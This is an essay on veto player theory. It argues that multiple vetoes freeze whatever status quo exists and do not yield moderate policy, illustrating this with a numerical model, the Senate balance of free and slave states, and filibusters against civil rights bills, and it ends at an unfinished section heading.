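# Why policy stability under many veto players does not guarantee moderate outcomes

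## What a veto player is and what vetoes keep in place

Veto player theory is a political science theory about how easily governments can change their policies. Veto players are the people or bodies whose agreement a change needs. George Tsebelis, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, set the theory out in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), and other researchers have since applied it to welfare states, inflation, trade agreements and the European Union. The underlying idea is much older. In the eighteenth century, Montesquieu praised a legislature of two parts in which each could block the other, and James Madison, arguing for the US Constitution, thought that the more two chambers differed, the less likely they were to join in a bad scheme.

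Many people also conclude that if many must agree, nobody can carry a single aim to an extreme, so policy ends up somewhere near the middle. American senators use this argument to defend the filibuster, which lets a minority of the Senate block a bill by refusing to end debate; ending debate takes 60 of the 100 votes. Senator Mitt Romney wrote in 2021 that the rule requires "compromise and middle ground" and has kept the country centered, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Romney defends filibuster amid Democrats' calls to change it* (2021). Senator Kyrsten Sinema, quoted in The New Republic, held that it "compels moderation". The argument has resurfaced in late 2026 because Democrats have won 56 Senate seats and are debating whether to abolish the rule. Rich Lowry (2026), in *The filibuster is a pillar of American government*, defends it as a bar to sweeping changes by temporary majorities. Dan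 Perry (2026), in *Congratulations, Chuck Schumer—Now Please Get Rid of the Filibuster*, grants that in theory it should produce more moderate laws and fewer violent swings, but rejects it because he thinks the parties no longer bargain in good faith.

Perry's complaint is about political culture, but the reasoning has a separate problem that would remain even if every senator were virtuous. If many people must agree to a change, we can infer something about which changes will pass but nothing about the policy already in force, which continues without anyone renewing their consent. The same problem arises outside legislatures. Someone worried about an optimizer, meaning a system (such as an AI) that searches for the outcomes that score highest on some goal, might hope to restrain it by surrounding it with decision-makers who want different things. That hope also assumes that the result will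 be moderate because many must agree.

### The terms

A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, contrasts Greece, where a vote of Parliament is enough to change the law, with the United States, where the House, the Senate and the President must all agree, unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override the President's veto. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, calls presidents and chambers institutional veto players because the constitution gives them their vetoes. A party whose votes a coalition government needs also has a veto, even if no constitution mentions it, and Tsebelis calls such parties partisan veto players.

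The status quo is the policy that applies if the players reach no agreement. This is usually the existing law, but Tsebelis concedes that "default solution" would be the better term, because failure to agree sometimes brings in a new policy. In countries whose laws carry over last year's budget if parliament passes no new one, last year's budget is the status quo. The status quo may also be endogenous, meaning that the players made it through their own earlier decisions.

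The winset is the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo. If it is empty, whatever anyone proposes, at least one player has no reason to accept it, so policy cannot change. Policy stability is the difficulty of moving far from the status quo, and Tsebelis uses the size of the winset as a proxy for it. A large winset contains many possible replacements for the current policy, so some are likely to survive other obstacles. A small winset rules out major change. If changing the law takes time or money, the players will not do it for a slight improvement, and if it takes neither, they will still make only a slight change.

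Tsebelis traces policy stability to the number of veto players, the distance between their positions, and the internal cohesion of each one.

His example of how the number of veto players matters is the European Union. Before 1987 the governments in the Council of Ministers decided in practice by unanimity, so every member state was a veto player. The Single European Act introduced decisions by qualified majority, which turned the Council into a single collective player. Hundreds of laws followed, and the member states completed the single market within five years. The distance between veto players explains why one government can be active on some issues and paralysed on others. A coalition of social democrats and Christian democrats may agree about pensions but disagree about religious schooling, so it will reform pensions repeatedly and leave the schools alone.

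Cohesion matters because most veto players are groups, and a group that decides by simple majority can assemble that majority from different members each time. Tsebelis replaces the group with a single point C at its centre and shows that every policy able to beat the status quo lies within a distance of d + 2r from C, where d is the distance from C to the status quo and r is the radius of a small central region called the yolk. If all the members want the same policy, r is zero and the group behaves like one person, but r is larger when their preferences are scattered, which makes a few more changes possible. That is why he expects small adjustments to American health policy even where a large reform, such as President Clinton's, fails. Under a supermajority rule, scattered preferences make change harder instead. The deciding vote belongs to the pivot, the member who determines whether the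 required majority is reached, and in a scattered chamber the 60th senator's policy position is far from the 50th's.

Adding a veto player does not always add an obstacle. If the newcomer's position lies between those of two existing players, the newcomer changes nothing, and Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". If the two outer players both prefer a proposal to the status quo, both are on the proposal's side of the midpoint between the proposal and the status quo. Anyone between the two players is on that side too and also agrees. In France, for example, a president who belongs to the parliamentary majority routinely signs the government's ordinances. When a right-wing majority sent its ordinances to President Mitterrand, a Socialist, he refused to sign, and the majority had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not block.

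### A line from 0 to 100

Suppose a policy is a number from 0 to 100, such as the percentage of medical bills that the state pays. Three veto players want 5, 55 and 60, and each prefers whichever of two policies is closer to the number they want. The table shows the range of policies that each player would accept in place of each of three status quos. Players are indifferent between the status quo and the policies at the ends of their range.

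| Status quo | Player at 5 | Player at 55 | Player at 60 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 to 20 | 20 to 90 | 20 to 100 | no change |
| 90 | 0 to 90 | 20 to 90 | 30 to 90 | 30 to 90 |
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 10 |

A status quo of 20 cannot change. Two of the three players think it far too low and the player at 5 thinks it too high, so one side would veto any move. The same holds for every status quo from 5 to 60. A policy of 6 is as stable as a policy of 50, although 6 is almost exactly what one player wants and far from what the other two want.

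The players can move a long way from 90 because all of them think it is too high. They may settle anywhere between 30 and 90, including at 55 or 89, depending on who makes the proposal. Tsebelis calls this player the agenda setter.

When the status quo is 0, vetoes allow little moderation. All three players again agree that the policy is too low, but they can raise it to 10 at most, because the player at 5 prefers 0 to anything above 10. In general, a status quo q above 60 can fall no lower than 120 − q, and one below 5 can rise no higher than 10 − q. The veto player nearest the status quo sets the limit, so if that player is close to an extreme policy, the policy can move only a little even when every player wants to change it.

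A fourth veto player at 30, apparently a centrist, would accept 20 to 40 in place of 20, 0 to 90 in place of 90, and 0 to 60 in place of 0. In each case, the options acceptable to all the veto players would stay the same. The player at 55 was already redundant in the same way, because the players at 5 and 60 alone determine which changes can pass. So the number of veto players can be misleading, and adding a centrist does not make the outcome more moderate.

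If no player had a veto and any two of the original three could decide by majority rule, with everyone free to propose, policy would end at 55 from every starting point. The players at 55 and 60 prefer 55 to anything lower, and the players at 5 and 55 prefer it to anything higher. On this line, then, the rule with fewer vetoes reliably brings policy to the group's middle. With vetoes, the players correct a status quo only when it lies outside their own range, and even then the correction may be slight.

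Perry's list of bills that died in the Senate includes a case similar to the frozen 20. In 2013 the Democrat Joe Manchin and the Republican Pat Toomey negotiated a modest extension of background checks on gun buyers. Senators voted 54 to 46 in favor, but the bill failed because it needed 60 votes. The 60-vote rule blocked a compromise that already had support from both parties, rather than an extreme proposal.

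The model makes strong assumptions. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, points out that Tsebelis gives every issue equal weight and allows no side payments. Without those assumptions, even a large number of veto players might agree easily if they cared about different things. The player at 5 might accept 40 on medical bills in return for a concession on roads. Michael Munger, a political scientist who reviewed Tsebelis's book for the Independent Institute, makes a related point when he describes a veto as a kind of property right, which its holder can trade for favours. Such trading makes a frozen policy easier to change, but it also rewards the player nearest the extreme, who must be given larger concessions the further the others want to go. Ganghof also warns that researchers cannot observe what veto players want and have to infer it from the behaviour they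 are trying to explain, so it is easy to invent an explanation for any deadlock afterwards.

### Two meanings of "middle"

When Romney says the filibuster keeps policy centered, he could mean centered among senators or among Americans. The two can differ because a veto player is someone whose consent the rules require, and the rules may leave out most of the people a policy affects.

If the status quo is again 90 and the population's median preference is 80, policy starts 10 points from the median. The three veto players, bargaining in good faith, agree on 40, which all three prefer to 90. The players at 5 and 60 have both compromised, and a newspaper would call the deal moderate, but policy is now 40 points from the median. Had the status quo been 20, the same players would have kept policy 60 points from the median indefinitely, even if no one argued for keeping it there.

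In this report, an outcome is moderate when it lies near the middle of what all affected people want, whatever the veto players think of it.

The middle of the U.S. Senate differs by design from the middle of the country, because each state elects two senators whatever its population. Lowry counts this arrangement among the Senate's merits. In the strongest version of his claim, Romney said that the power of the Senate minority makes policies "inevitably tack toward the center". In Outside the Beltway's *Minority Power in the Senate*, a critic quotes this line and objects that the allocation of seats already gives a minority extra power before any filibuster begins. Even a rule that brought every law to the exact middle of the Senate would not determine how far that point was from the middle of the country.

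### What stability is worth

Tsebelis writes that the value of stability depends on where the status quo lies. People who like the status quo will like stability, and people who dislike it will want change. He never claimed that vetoes make policy moderate or good. In the 2000 paper he admits that the point looks trivial, but adds, "I have been surprised by how often people ignore this tautology". His 2002 book gives examples on both sides. Being able to change policy quickly is welcome when a small minority controls the government, as in France before the Revolution or South Africa under white rule, while being unable to change it is welcome once a country has established civil rights.

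Tsebelis applies the same reasoning to public debt. Several economists had argued that governments with many veto players run high deficits. He expects them to keep running whatever deficits they are used to, high in Italy and low in Switzerland. The two countries face similar obstacles to changing policy, but their deficits differ because they started at different levels.

Senator Mike Lee defended policy stability in *The Filibuster* (2022), a speech to the Senate. He warned that without the 60-vote rule, tax rates, the criminal code and the size of the Supreme Court could change drastically every few years, until no ordinary citizen could keep track of the law. He compared the filibuster to the keel of a large ship. The New Republic's reply to Sinema also applies to Lee. A Senate veto stabilizes only policies that must pass through the Senate, and Presidents Trump and Biden each spent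 their first weeks in office reversing their predecessor's policies by executive order.

Economists argue more precisely that veto players can make a government's promises easier to believe. A government that wants factories may promise to tax them lightly, but once they are built, it has a reason to raise the tax. Investors who foresee this will not build, but they have less to fear if several veto players would have to agree to the increase. Tsebelis cites work by Witold Henisz, who found higher growth and investment where the political system could not easily change the economic rules. This is a real benefit, but it comes from the policy staying put, wherever it is on the line from 0 to 100, so an investor can plan around a 6 as comfortably as around a 50.

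Credible promises usually come with rigid policy, but Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein (2010), in *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, dispute that they must. Across countries they find no negative correlation between the number of veto players and the ability to adapt policy, and they note that Chile both keeps its promises better than Argentina and adjusts better to shocks. They explain this with models in which the same players interact repeatedly. Someone who expects to hold a veto in future has less need to make today's policy hard to change, so having more veto players can leave policy more flexible. The finding deserves some weight, although the absence of a correlation across countries is weak evidence about causes. Their models also concern shocks after which every player gains from adjusting, so they are less reassuring when the players disagree about the direction of change, as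 the players at 5 and 60 do over a status quo of 20.

Munger is the least apologetic defender of vetoes. He recalls the *liberum veto* of seventeenth-century Poland, under which a single noble could end a session of parliament and void everything it had done. Most people now blame that rule for Poland's downfall. Munger is not so sure, since he thinks there are worse things than a weak government and that stability is "something to cherish". His position is coherent because he has in mind a status quo in which government does little, but a reader who pictures a different status quo has no reason to agree with him.

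The classic statement, older than all of these, is Alexander Hamilton's *The Federalist 73*, published in March 1788 while New York was debating whether to ratify the Constitution. It defended the President's power to return a bill to Congress, where it would die unless two-thirds of each house passed it again. Hamilton's main reason was self-defence, since a President without a veto could lose his powers to the legislature one resolution at a time. His other reason was protection against bad laws that pass "through haste, inadvertence, or design". To critics who asked why one man should be wiser than a whole legislature, Hamilton answered that he need not be, because legislators are fallible, and the more often people in different situations examine a measure, the fewer errors will get through. He added that bad motives are much less likely to influence every branch of government at once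 than to influence each in turn.

He then acknowledged that a power to prevent bad laws is also a power to prevent good ones. But he considered constant change in the laws the greatest blemish of the American governments of his day, so he thought any institution that kept things in the state "in which they may happen to be at any given period" was likelier to do good than harm. He believed that defeating a number of bad laws would more than make up for losing a few good ones.

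Whether a veto blocks more bad bills than good ones depends on the status quo. Suppose policies run from 0 to 100 and the middle of everyone's wishes is 50. If the law is at 50, every bill that changes it moves it away from the middle, so by that measure a veto can only help. If the law is at 0, every bill that sets it between 0 and 100 brings it closer to the middle, so a veto can only hurt. Hamilton's argument about errors has the same limit. Repeated examination catches mistakes in new bills, but it doesn't catch mistakes in existing laws, and a bill to repeal a mistaken law has to pass every examiner.

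Hamilton's support for vetoes was also more limited than his modern admirers suppose. The Constitutional Convention had chosen a veto that Congress could override instead of an absolute one, and Hamilton expected presidents to use it too seldom rather than too often. In a Brookings commentary, the economist Alice Rivlin's family, who finished her last book, point out that he and Madison wanted a simple majority to decide most business in the Senate. Both men had seen supermajority rules slow lawmaking under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, and Madison wrote in *Federalist 58* that such a requirement would reverse "the fundamental principle of free government".

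## Slavery and the balance of free and slave states in the Senate

When Hamilton praised institutions that keep the laws as they happen to be, slavery was legal in most American states. For more than seventy years afterward, no national law ended slavery where it existed, and then the country fought a civil war. Political scientists and historians disagree about how much of that stability came from a veto in the Senate.

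The best-known account, by the Stanford political scientist Barry Weingast (2002) in *Institutions and Political Commitment*, starts from the premise that the slaveholding South would take part in the Union only if its property in slaves was safe. The Constitution protected slaveholders by leaving property law to the states, allowing Congress to legislate for the return of runaways, and counting three-fifths of the enslaved population when allotting House seats. Weingast thinks these protections together could not have held off an antislavery coalition. The free states had more people, and the slave states never held a majority in the House.

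The Senate was different because each state has two seats. As long as there were as many slave states as free states, Northern votes alone could not give a bill against slavery a majority. Weingast calls the informal practice of keeping the numbers equal the balance rule. In his account, the two sections had reached balance by 1796, with eight states each, and Congress then admitted new states in pairs until 1850.

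The rule worked mainly through politicians' expectations. A Northerner who attacked slavery in Congress would suffer politically and then lose in the Senate, so most did not try. In Tsebelis's terms, the South was a veto player, and the winset on slavery in the existing states was empty. The serious crises of 1818–20, 1846–50 and 1854–61 all arose over new territory, where politicians had to decide how to extend the balance.

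In February 1819 James Tallmadge, a New York congressman, proposed two conditions for admitting Missouri as a state. One would bar anyone from bringing more slaves into it, and the other would free slaves born there after statehood when they reached 25. The House passed the first by 87 votes to 76 and the second by 82 to 78, and the Senate rejected them by 22 to 16 and 31 to 7, according to DeWitt and Schwartz in *Congress, Constituents, and Compromise in Antebellum America*. The South won because Northern senators voted with it, as McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (1999) point out in *Congress and the Territorial Expansion of the United States*. It did not have a veto of its own, because Alabama had not yet entered and the free states had two more senators than the slave states. The 31 to 7 vote suggests that the Senate of 1819 would have refused even gradual emancipation whatever the number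 of slave states.

### Calhoun's mutual veto

John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and former Vice President, wrote the fullest defence of this kind of veto. His essay *A Disquisition on Government* appeared in 1851, a year after his death, and is reprinted in the modern collection *Union and Liberty*. Calhoun uses taxes to explain why people fight for control of the government. Tax money goes to officials, contractors and suppliers, so some people pay in more than they get back and others get back more than they pay, and the two groups will fight for control. Elections don't prevent this, he argues, because a majority is as tempted to abuse power as a king is. Written limits don't prevent it either, since the majority will interpret them to suit itself.

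Calhoun's remedy was to give every major interest in the community a veto over the others. He called the consent of all these interests the concurrent majority, to distinguish it from the numerical majority that wins an ordinary vote. To those who expected deadlock, he answered that when people must act, and can act only together, "the necessity of the case will force to a compromise". His example was the jury, whose twelve members are picked without regard to their opinions but nearly always reach a verdict, because the need to agree makes them willing to listen. He thought the pressure on a government would be stronger still, since a government that stopped would bring anarchy. He expected each interest to give up measures that helped it at the others' expense, and representatives to compete over who could yield the most.

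Calhoun also cited historical examples, including the Polish *liberum veto* and the council of the Six Nations, the Native American confederacy in New York, whose 42 members each held a veto. He admitted that Poland lost its independence, but blamed powerful neighbours who had meddled in the election of its kings.

Calhoun's argument that necessity leads to compromise, as it does on a jury, holds when failure to agree is a disaster for everyone. He assumed it would be because he pictured a government that halts without unanimous consent. But when senators failed to agree about slavery in South Carolina, the government kept running and slavery continued. Southern senators lost nothing by blocking a bill against slavery, so only those who wanted change were under pressure to compromise. Unlike jurors, slaveholding senators also had a financial stake in the outcome.

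The tariff dispute of 1832–33 fits Calhoun's theory better, because the alternative to a deal was an armed clash that both sides had reason to fear. South Carolina declared federal tariff laws void within its borders, and President Andrew Jackson threatened to send soldiers. South Carolina then backed down and Congress passed a compromise tariff, which Calhoun had helped to negotiate.

The other difficulty is who receives a veto. Calhoun wanted one for each portion of the community that government action might affect "unequally and injuriously". By that test enslaved people, who were more than half of South Carolina's population, had the strongest claim, but he never considered giving them one. His essay describes liberty as "a reward to be earned", which some peoples are too "degraded" to enjoy. In *Is the Concurrent Majority Theory Faithful to the Ideals of the Constitution?*, a paired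 debate by Myers and Read, the case against Calhoun is that he defended only minorities who were already relatively privileged. In *Majority Rule versus Consensus* (2009), Read takes Calhoun's criticism of majority rule seriously but concludes that rule by consensus favours minorities who happen to be strategically placed.

### The compromises of 1820 and 1850

Congress reached two famous settlements while the free and slave states were balanced or nearly so, and these are the obvious evidence for Calhoun's claim that vetoes force compromise. The Missouri Compromise of 1820 admitted Missouri as a slave state and Maine as a free one. It also banned slavery north of latitude 36°30′ in the rest of the Louisiana Purchase, the western land bought from France in 1803. The Compromise of 1850 admitted California as a free state and ended slave auctions in the District of Columbia. In exchange, the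 South got a much harsher law for recapturing runaways and no ban on slavery in the new territories of Utah and New Mexico.

DeWitt and Schwartz examined the votes on the Missouri Compromise and found that neither the North nor the South had conceded anything. In 1820 the House rejected the compromise as a single package. Henry Clay, the Speaker, then had members vote separately on slavery in Missouri and on the 36°30′ line. Only 53 members voted for both parts. The other 126 voted for the part their side liked and against the other. Both parts passed because the 53 joined each side in turn.

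In 1850 Clay, by then a senator, tried to pass a single large bill, but the Senate removed its provisions one by one. Senator Stephen Douglas of Illinois then got the contents passed as six separate bills. Only 14 of the 60 senators opposed none of the six, and eight of those 14 did not vote on the fugitive slave bill.

DeWitt and Schwartz explain this with three groups. The North wants measure *n*, the South wants measure *s*, and a middle group wants both. If the middle group forms a majority with the North on *n* and with the South on *s*, both measures pass. The result looks like a compromise, although most members may have preferred that neither measure pass. DeWitt and Schwartz grant that the votes alone cannot rule out that the North and South would have traded votes if the middle group had not made it unnecessary. But evidence from voters and state legislatures suggests otherwise.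 After 1820, only 25 percent of Northern House members who had compromised won re-election, against 43 percent of those who had voted to abolish slavery in Missouri. Before the 1850 session, 14 of the 15 Northern state legislatures instructed their members of Congress to keep slavery out of the new territories.

So the middle group produced these settlements by majority vote. They were not moderate by this report's definition, which counts everyone a policy affects. The 36°30′ line did keep slavery out of a very large region, but the 1820 settlement gave up the plan to free children born to slaves in Missouri, and the 1850 settlement included a law that made escape more dangerous for enslaved people everywhere. A midpoint between the demands of Northern and Southern white politicians was far from the middle once the interests of enslaved people are counted. Enslaved people had no veto or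 vote, and under the three-fifths rule their numbers gave additional House seats to the states that enslaved them.

### How firm was the balance?

McCarty and colleagues accept that balance in the Senate was a major issue before the Civil War, but they doubt that the South could ever rely on it as a commitment. The dates when states were admitted are part of the reason for doubt.

| Year | Free states | Slave states | Most recent admissions |
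|---|---|---|---|
| 1796 | 8 | 8 | Tennessee |
| 1803 | 9 | 8 | Ohio |
| 1812 | 9 | 9 | Louisiana |
| 1821 | 12 | 12 | Maine, Missouri |
| 1837 | 13 | 13 | Arkansas, Michigan |
| 1845 | 13 | 15 | Florida, Texas |
| 1848 | 15 | 15 | Iowa, Wisconsin |
| 1850 | 16 | 15 | California |
| 1859 | 18 | 15 | Minnesota, Oregon |

Ohio entered the Union under Thomas Jefferson, a Southern president, without a slave state to balance it, and the next slave state, Louisiana, entered nine years later. The equal number of free and slave states in 1796 may not have been deliberate either. Northern abolitionists put almost no pressure on the South in those years, and New York, counted as one of the eight free states, did not fully abolish slavery until 1827. McCarty and colleagues think Southern demand for balance grew later, as abolitionists turned their attention to the South.

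Their larger objection is that Southern members were "almost literally, giving away the ranch" in 1820. If the South depended on equal numbers in the Senate, it should not have accepted the 36°30′ line, because most of the land that would become states lay north of it. Over the next four decades Congress admitted only three slave states from south of the line, and six free states. The South avoided the consequences for a generation because settlers moved slowly into the northern plains. Once enough people had moved to a territory, they demanded statehood, and no bargain in Washington could control where they settled.

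Some of the evidence in the same paper supports Weingast. The Senate passed the Arkansas and Michigan bills one after the other, and the votes split by party with no North–South division, although the same Congress divided by section on other slavery questions. That is what one would expect if pairing free and slave states took slavery out of the argument over new states. But this is evidence of a practice in the 1830s and doesn't establish that a rule had been in force since 1796.

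Historians have usually explained the long calm differently. In Mongin's (2018) summary, they hold that slavery became divisive only after a time, while the Democratic Party that followed Andrew Jackson held Northern and Southern interests together. Bates, Greif, Weingast and colleagues (2000) respond to this kind of criticism in *Analytic Narratives Revisited*. They concede that Weingast's account leaves out many causes of the war, but argue that the balance rule underlies several of them. Their main example is the Kansas-Nebraska Act of 1854, in which Democratic leaders repealed the 36°30′ line and provoked a Northern reaction that ruined their party's position. They say historians never ask why the Democrats did it, and answer that the party had to find another slave state to restore the balance.

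McCarty and colleagues offer the more ordinary explanation that Douglas used the Act to win Southern votes for a northern railway route to the Pacific. Both motives could have been at work, so the Act does not settle the matter. Levi and Weingast (2022), in *Analytic Narratives and Case Studies*, acknowledge that the balance rule is unique and that only some of its implications can be tested. It seems safest to treat the balance as one of several supports for a policy that also relied on a national party and the indifference of many Northerners.

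### From a frozen policy to a war

By the 1850s the conditions that had made balance possible were disappearing. Immigration made the North grow faster than the South. Weingast argues that the cotton boom made slaves too expensive to use profitably in the West, and without slaveholding settlers the region could not produce new slave states. The Kansas-Nebraska Act let settlers decide whether to allow slavery, so each side rushed in settlers, and armed bands fought for control of the polls. Kansas entered the Union as a free state in January 1861.

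Abraham Lincoln had by then won the presidency without carrying any Southern state. Grossman (2003), in *and six hundred thousand men were dead*, notes that every earlier president had been a Southerner or had had significant Southern support, so slaveholders now lost the protection of the presidential veto as well. Lincoln promised to leave slavery alone where it existed. The most persuasive part of Weingast's account is his explanation that this did not reassure slaveholders because Lincoln could not bind the next president to his promise. Eleven of the fifteen slave states seceded.

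DeWitt and Schwartz point out that California and Oregon, though free states, sent Democrats with Southern sympathies to the Senate, so the South still had an effective veto there up to the war. If so, slaveholders left the Union before losing the veto that was supposed to keep them in it. Weingast's theory can account for this because it concerns future security, and friendly senators from California could be replaced at the next election. But then the number of slave states matters less than what slaveholders feared.

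Grossman asks why the two sides could not simply write a new bargain, and answers with a small model. Let X be the policy on slavery, from 0 (no limits on slaveholding) to 1 (the Northern policy of excluding slavery from the territories, which slaveholders thought would ruin them). The North has won an election, and the constitution says it may not set X above some limit L. The South can accept this or fight. Q is the North's chance of winning a war, after which the winner imposes its favourite policy. A is how much the South cares about the issue, and C is what a war would cost it. The South accepts the election if

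A(1 − L) ≥ A(1 − Q) − C, which simplifies to L ≤ Q + C/A.

If Q is 0.6 and C/A is 0.3, the South will tolerate any limit up to 0.9. If the stakes triple while the cost of war stays the same, C/A falls to 0.1 and the South will tolerate only 0.7. The North will respect a limit only if it leaves the North enough of what it wants, and the North is more tempted to break a limit when the South could not easily reverse the result. Grossman points out that slaveholders would have had trouble re-establishing slavery among people who had begun to live as free. He concludes that by 1861 both sides cared so much, relative to the expected cost of war, that no peaceful settlement was possible. The Crittenden Compromise of December 1860, perhaps the most serious of several failed attempts at a settlement, would have written protection for slavery into the Constitution, but both sides rejected it.

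The model also suggests how an unchanging policy can undermine the government that protects it. Laws on slavery in the South changed little, but the number of enslaved people counted in the census rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860, and the price of each person rose too. Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, justified secession by the threat to property "worth thousands of millions of dollars". Over the same decades, more Northerners came to regard slavery as intolerable. Vetoes can keep a law in place while prices, populations and moral opinion change around it, and by the time the protection gave way, the two sides were further apart than when it began.

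Weingast would object that the regime collapsed when the veto failed, so the veto deserves credit for the peace before 1861. *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules* (Rodriguez and Weingast 2025) generalises the point, arguing that a constitution survives only if it limits what people can lose when their opponents take power, and that vetoes should therefore protect groups able to overthrow it. *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (Mittal and Weingast 2013) judges that by about 1800 American democracy could sustain itself on every issue except slavery. This is a serious defence of vetoes, and without the concessions there might have been no Union, or an earlier war. But it protects groups according to their power to do damage. Slaveholders received a veto because they could break up the country, while enslaved people, who could not, had to wait for their freedom.

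The delay did not bring a gradual settlement closer. Britain had freed the slaves in its West Indian colonies in the 1830s and compensated their owners, a policy between the two extremes of Grossman's scale. The historian Robert Fogel, whom Grossman cites, thinks a peaceful abolition of that kind had no chance in the United States after 1845, because Southern planters associated emancipation in the West Indies with ruined estates and broken promises. Policy instead moved from one end of the scale to the other in a war that killed about 600,000 people.

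## The filibuster and segregation, 1890 to 1964

After the Civil War, constitutional amendments gave Black Americans citizenship, equal protection and, for men, the vote. By the 1890s white politicians in the South were undoing much of this with segregation laws, voting restrictions and violence. Between 1890 and 1964 the House of Representatives passed at least fourteen bills against parts of that system. Only three became law, in 1957, 1960 and 1964, and the others failed in the Senate. After slavery ended, Southern senators could no longer rely on the balance of free and slave states, so they used the filibuster to protect segregation.

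### Ending debate in the Senate

In the House, a simple majority can end debate and call a vote. Senators deleted their version of that rule by mistake early in the nineteenth century, according to the political scientist Sarah Binder, quoted in *The history of the filibuster as 'Jim Crow relic'* (Jacobson, 2020). Opponents of a bill could then keep talking until its supporters gave up. By the 1850s senators were calling this a filibuster, a word that the U.S. Senate's *About Filibusters and Cloture* traces to a name for Caribbean pirates.

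Senators adopted cloture, a vote to end debate, in 1917, after a few of them had blocked President Woodrow Wilson's plan to arm merchant ships against German submarines. *The Filibuster and Filibuster Reform in the U.S. Senate, 1917–1975* (Wawro, 2010) describes the later changes.

| Period | Votes needed to end debate |
|---|---|
| Before 1917 | No vote could end it |
| 1917 to 1949 | Two-thirds of the senators voting |
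| 1949 to 1959 | Two-thirds of all senators (64 of 96) |
| 1959 to 1975 | Two-thirds of the senators voting |
| Since 1975 | Three-fifths of all senators (60 of 100) |

In 1948 the senator presiding ruled that cloture applied to a bill but not to the motion to take the bill up, so opponents could filibuster the motion without limit. The 1949 revision extended cloture to those motions, but in exchange it raised the threshold, which made an absence equivalent to a vote against cloture. It also exempted motions to change the rules, so for the next ten years senators could filibuster any attempt to weaken the filibuster, and no number of votes could end the debate.

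Filibusters often tired a bill's supporters more than the senators blocking it. An essay republished by Portside describes the methods of Richard Russell, a Georgia Democrat who entered the Senate in 1933 and came to lead its Southern bloc. When Russell saw tired opponents leave the chamber, he demanded a count of those present. If fewer than half the members appeared, the Senate had to adjourn, and the bill's supporters lost another day. Russell told his own side to stay away, so Northerners had to make up the quorum and were exhausted by the cloture vote, while the Southerners were rested.

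### The elections bill and the lynching bills

The Federal Elections Bill would have let federal officials supervise congressional elections, including in the South. The House passed it in July 1890 by 155 votes to 149, and Southern Democrats filibustered it that winter in the Senate, which then had no cloture rule. Gregory Koger, a political scientist at the University of Miami, told Jacobson that this was the Republicans' last real effort to protect Black voters in the South. They had not expected such fierce opposition, and they found that few Northerners cared. Congress then largely stopped considering civil rights for a generation.

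The campaign against lynching brought the subject back to Congress. Tuskegee University counted 4,723 people lynched between 1882 and 1968, more than 70 percent of them Black, as the political scientists Jeffery Jenkins and Justin Peck report in Good Authority. Murder was already a crime in every state, but Southern sheriffs and juries rarely punished a mob. Leonidas Dyer, a Missouri Republican with many Black constituents, proposed having federal prosecutors charge the killers and fining counties that failed to prevent a lynching. The House passed his bill in January 1922.

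The Senate had a Republican majority, but Southern Democrats blocked the bill by reading aloud from books and newspapers, some for as long as eight hours. On December 2 the Republicans gave up. Zier and Witt (2021), in *For 100 years, the filibuster has been used to deny Black rights*, doubt that most Republicans had expected to win. Many had backed the bill to attract Black voters before the November elections. Senator William Borah of Idaho refused to vote for cloture, saying the bill was unconstitutional. Years later he boasted to the scholar W. E. B. Du Bois that the affair was a fine example of "how we played politics". James Weldon Johnson, who led the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), blamed the Republican majority and the Southern Democrats equally.

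In 1935 Russell and his colleagues stopped another anti-lynching bill in six days. Two years later the House passed a third, by 277 votes to 120, according to Voteview's *75th Congress > House > Vote 27*. The Senate debated it for six weeks in early 1938. The U.S. Senate's *Cloture Motions* records two attempts to end the debate, which failed 37 to 51 in January and 42 to 46 in February.

Neither cloture attempt won even a simple majority, but the bill itself seemed to have far more support. Time reported that its sponsors had been counting on more than seventy senators to pass it. Between the two cloture votes, senators refused by 52 to 34 to set it aside for a spending bill, according to Voteview's *75th Congress > Senate > Vote 103*. Some of them may have supported the bill but objected on principle to cutting off debate, a reluctance Wawro finds common in these years. Others may have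 been glad to support a bill they expected the Southerners to stop. After the second cloture vote, Time reported, 58 senators voted to lay the bill aside.

The House passed another anti-lynching bill in 1940, but it also failed in the Senate. Neither chamber passed another until 2018. Congress finally made lynching a federal hate crime in 2022, when the House voted 422 to 3 and the Senate agreed unanimously. Members had introduced more than 240 such bills since 1900. A single senator, Rand Paul of Kentucky, caused the last delay in 2020 when he refused to let the bill pass without a formal vote because he thought it defined lynching too broadly. Its sponsors revised the wording with him, and he became a co-sponsor. Defenders of Senate procedure could fairly cite this as an objection that improved a bill, although by then almost nobody in Congress opposed its purpose.

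### Poll taxes and fair employment

Several Southern states charged citizens a fee to vote, called a poll tax, which kept many poor people of both races from voting. Congressional Quarterly's *Chronology Of Legislation On Civil Rights* records that the House voted to abolish the tax in federal elections in 1942, 1943, 1945, 1947 and 1949, each time by more than two to one.

Senators filibustered the poll tax bills of 1942, 1943 and 1945, and the cloture votes failed. During the 1942 filibuster, the majority leader, Alben Barkley, sent the sergeant at arms to round up five absent Southern senators, as the U.S. Senate's *Arrests Compel Senate Quorum* recounts. In July 1946 a majority voted for cloture on a poll tax bill for the first time, but the 39 to 33 vote was nine short of two-thirds. The 1947 bill reached the Senate floor in 1948 and failed after the ruling on motions to take up a bill.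 The 1949 bill never got out of committee.

The other long fight was over job discrimination. In 1941 President Roosevelt had created a wartime committee against discrimination in hiring, and supporters wanted a permanent Fair Employment Practices Commission that could enforce its decisions in court. According to the U.S. Senate's figures, senators voted 48 to 36 to end debate in February 1946, after an 18-day filibuster, again short of two-thirds. Two more votes in 1950 went 52 to 32 and 55 to 33, but by then the rule required 64 votes.

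In 1950 the House passed a weaker bill with a purely voluntary commission, and some senators hoped the Senate would accept it. President Truman refused to consider it. If a filibuster pushes both sides toward compromise, it might have produced one here, but supporters preferred no law to a commission without powers.

### Who held the veto

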